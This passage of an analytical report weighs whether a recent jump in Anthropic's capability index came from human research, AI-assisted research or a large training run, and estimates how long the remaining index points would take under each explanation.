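The main change between April and November was in the explanation. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic attributed the bend to human research. It had interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify, and they said the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the part it could least substantiate in public. Staff had also investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, and found the contributions smaller than claimed. In November, METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

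Both explanations could be right, each for a different period. The methods behind Mythos Preview were developed when only weaker models were available to help. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview in February, so any contribution it made to research could appear only in later models. The index doesn't record human and AI contributions separately, so the same bend would appear whether the ideas came from people or from AI.

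Training compute could also produce a jump. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as an ECI point, 5.8 points correspond to between 2.8 and 4.5 times as much effective compute, which one unusually large training run could provide. Halstead notes in the AI Futures Project's August update that the group's data don't fully account for a rumoured "pretraining overhang", or room for quick gains from more pre-training, which might push progress above the trend in 2026. A lasting doubling of the rate of progress is much harder to explain this way, because if efficiency improves tenfold a year, training compute would have to grow about 250-fold a year instead of fivefold.

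The forecast depends on what raised the score. A large training run or a human discovery gives little reason to expect faster growth afterwards, so the 26.5 points remaining from the August level would still take 21 months. If AI assistance has lastingly raised growth to 1.9 times its old rate, and the public index rises in the same way, those points would take 11 months, or less if the assistance keeps improving.
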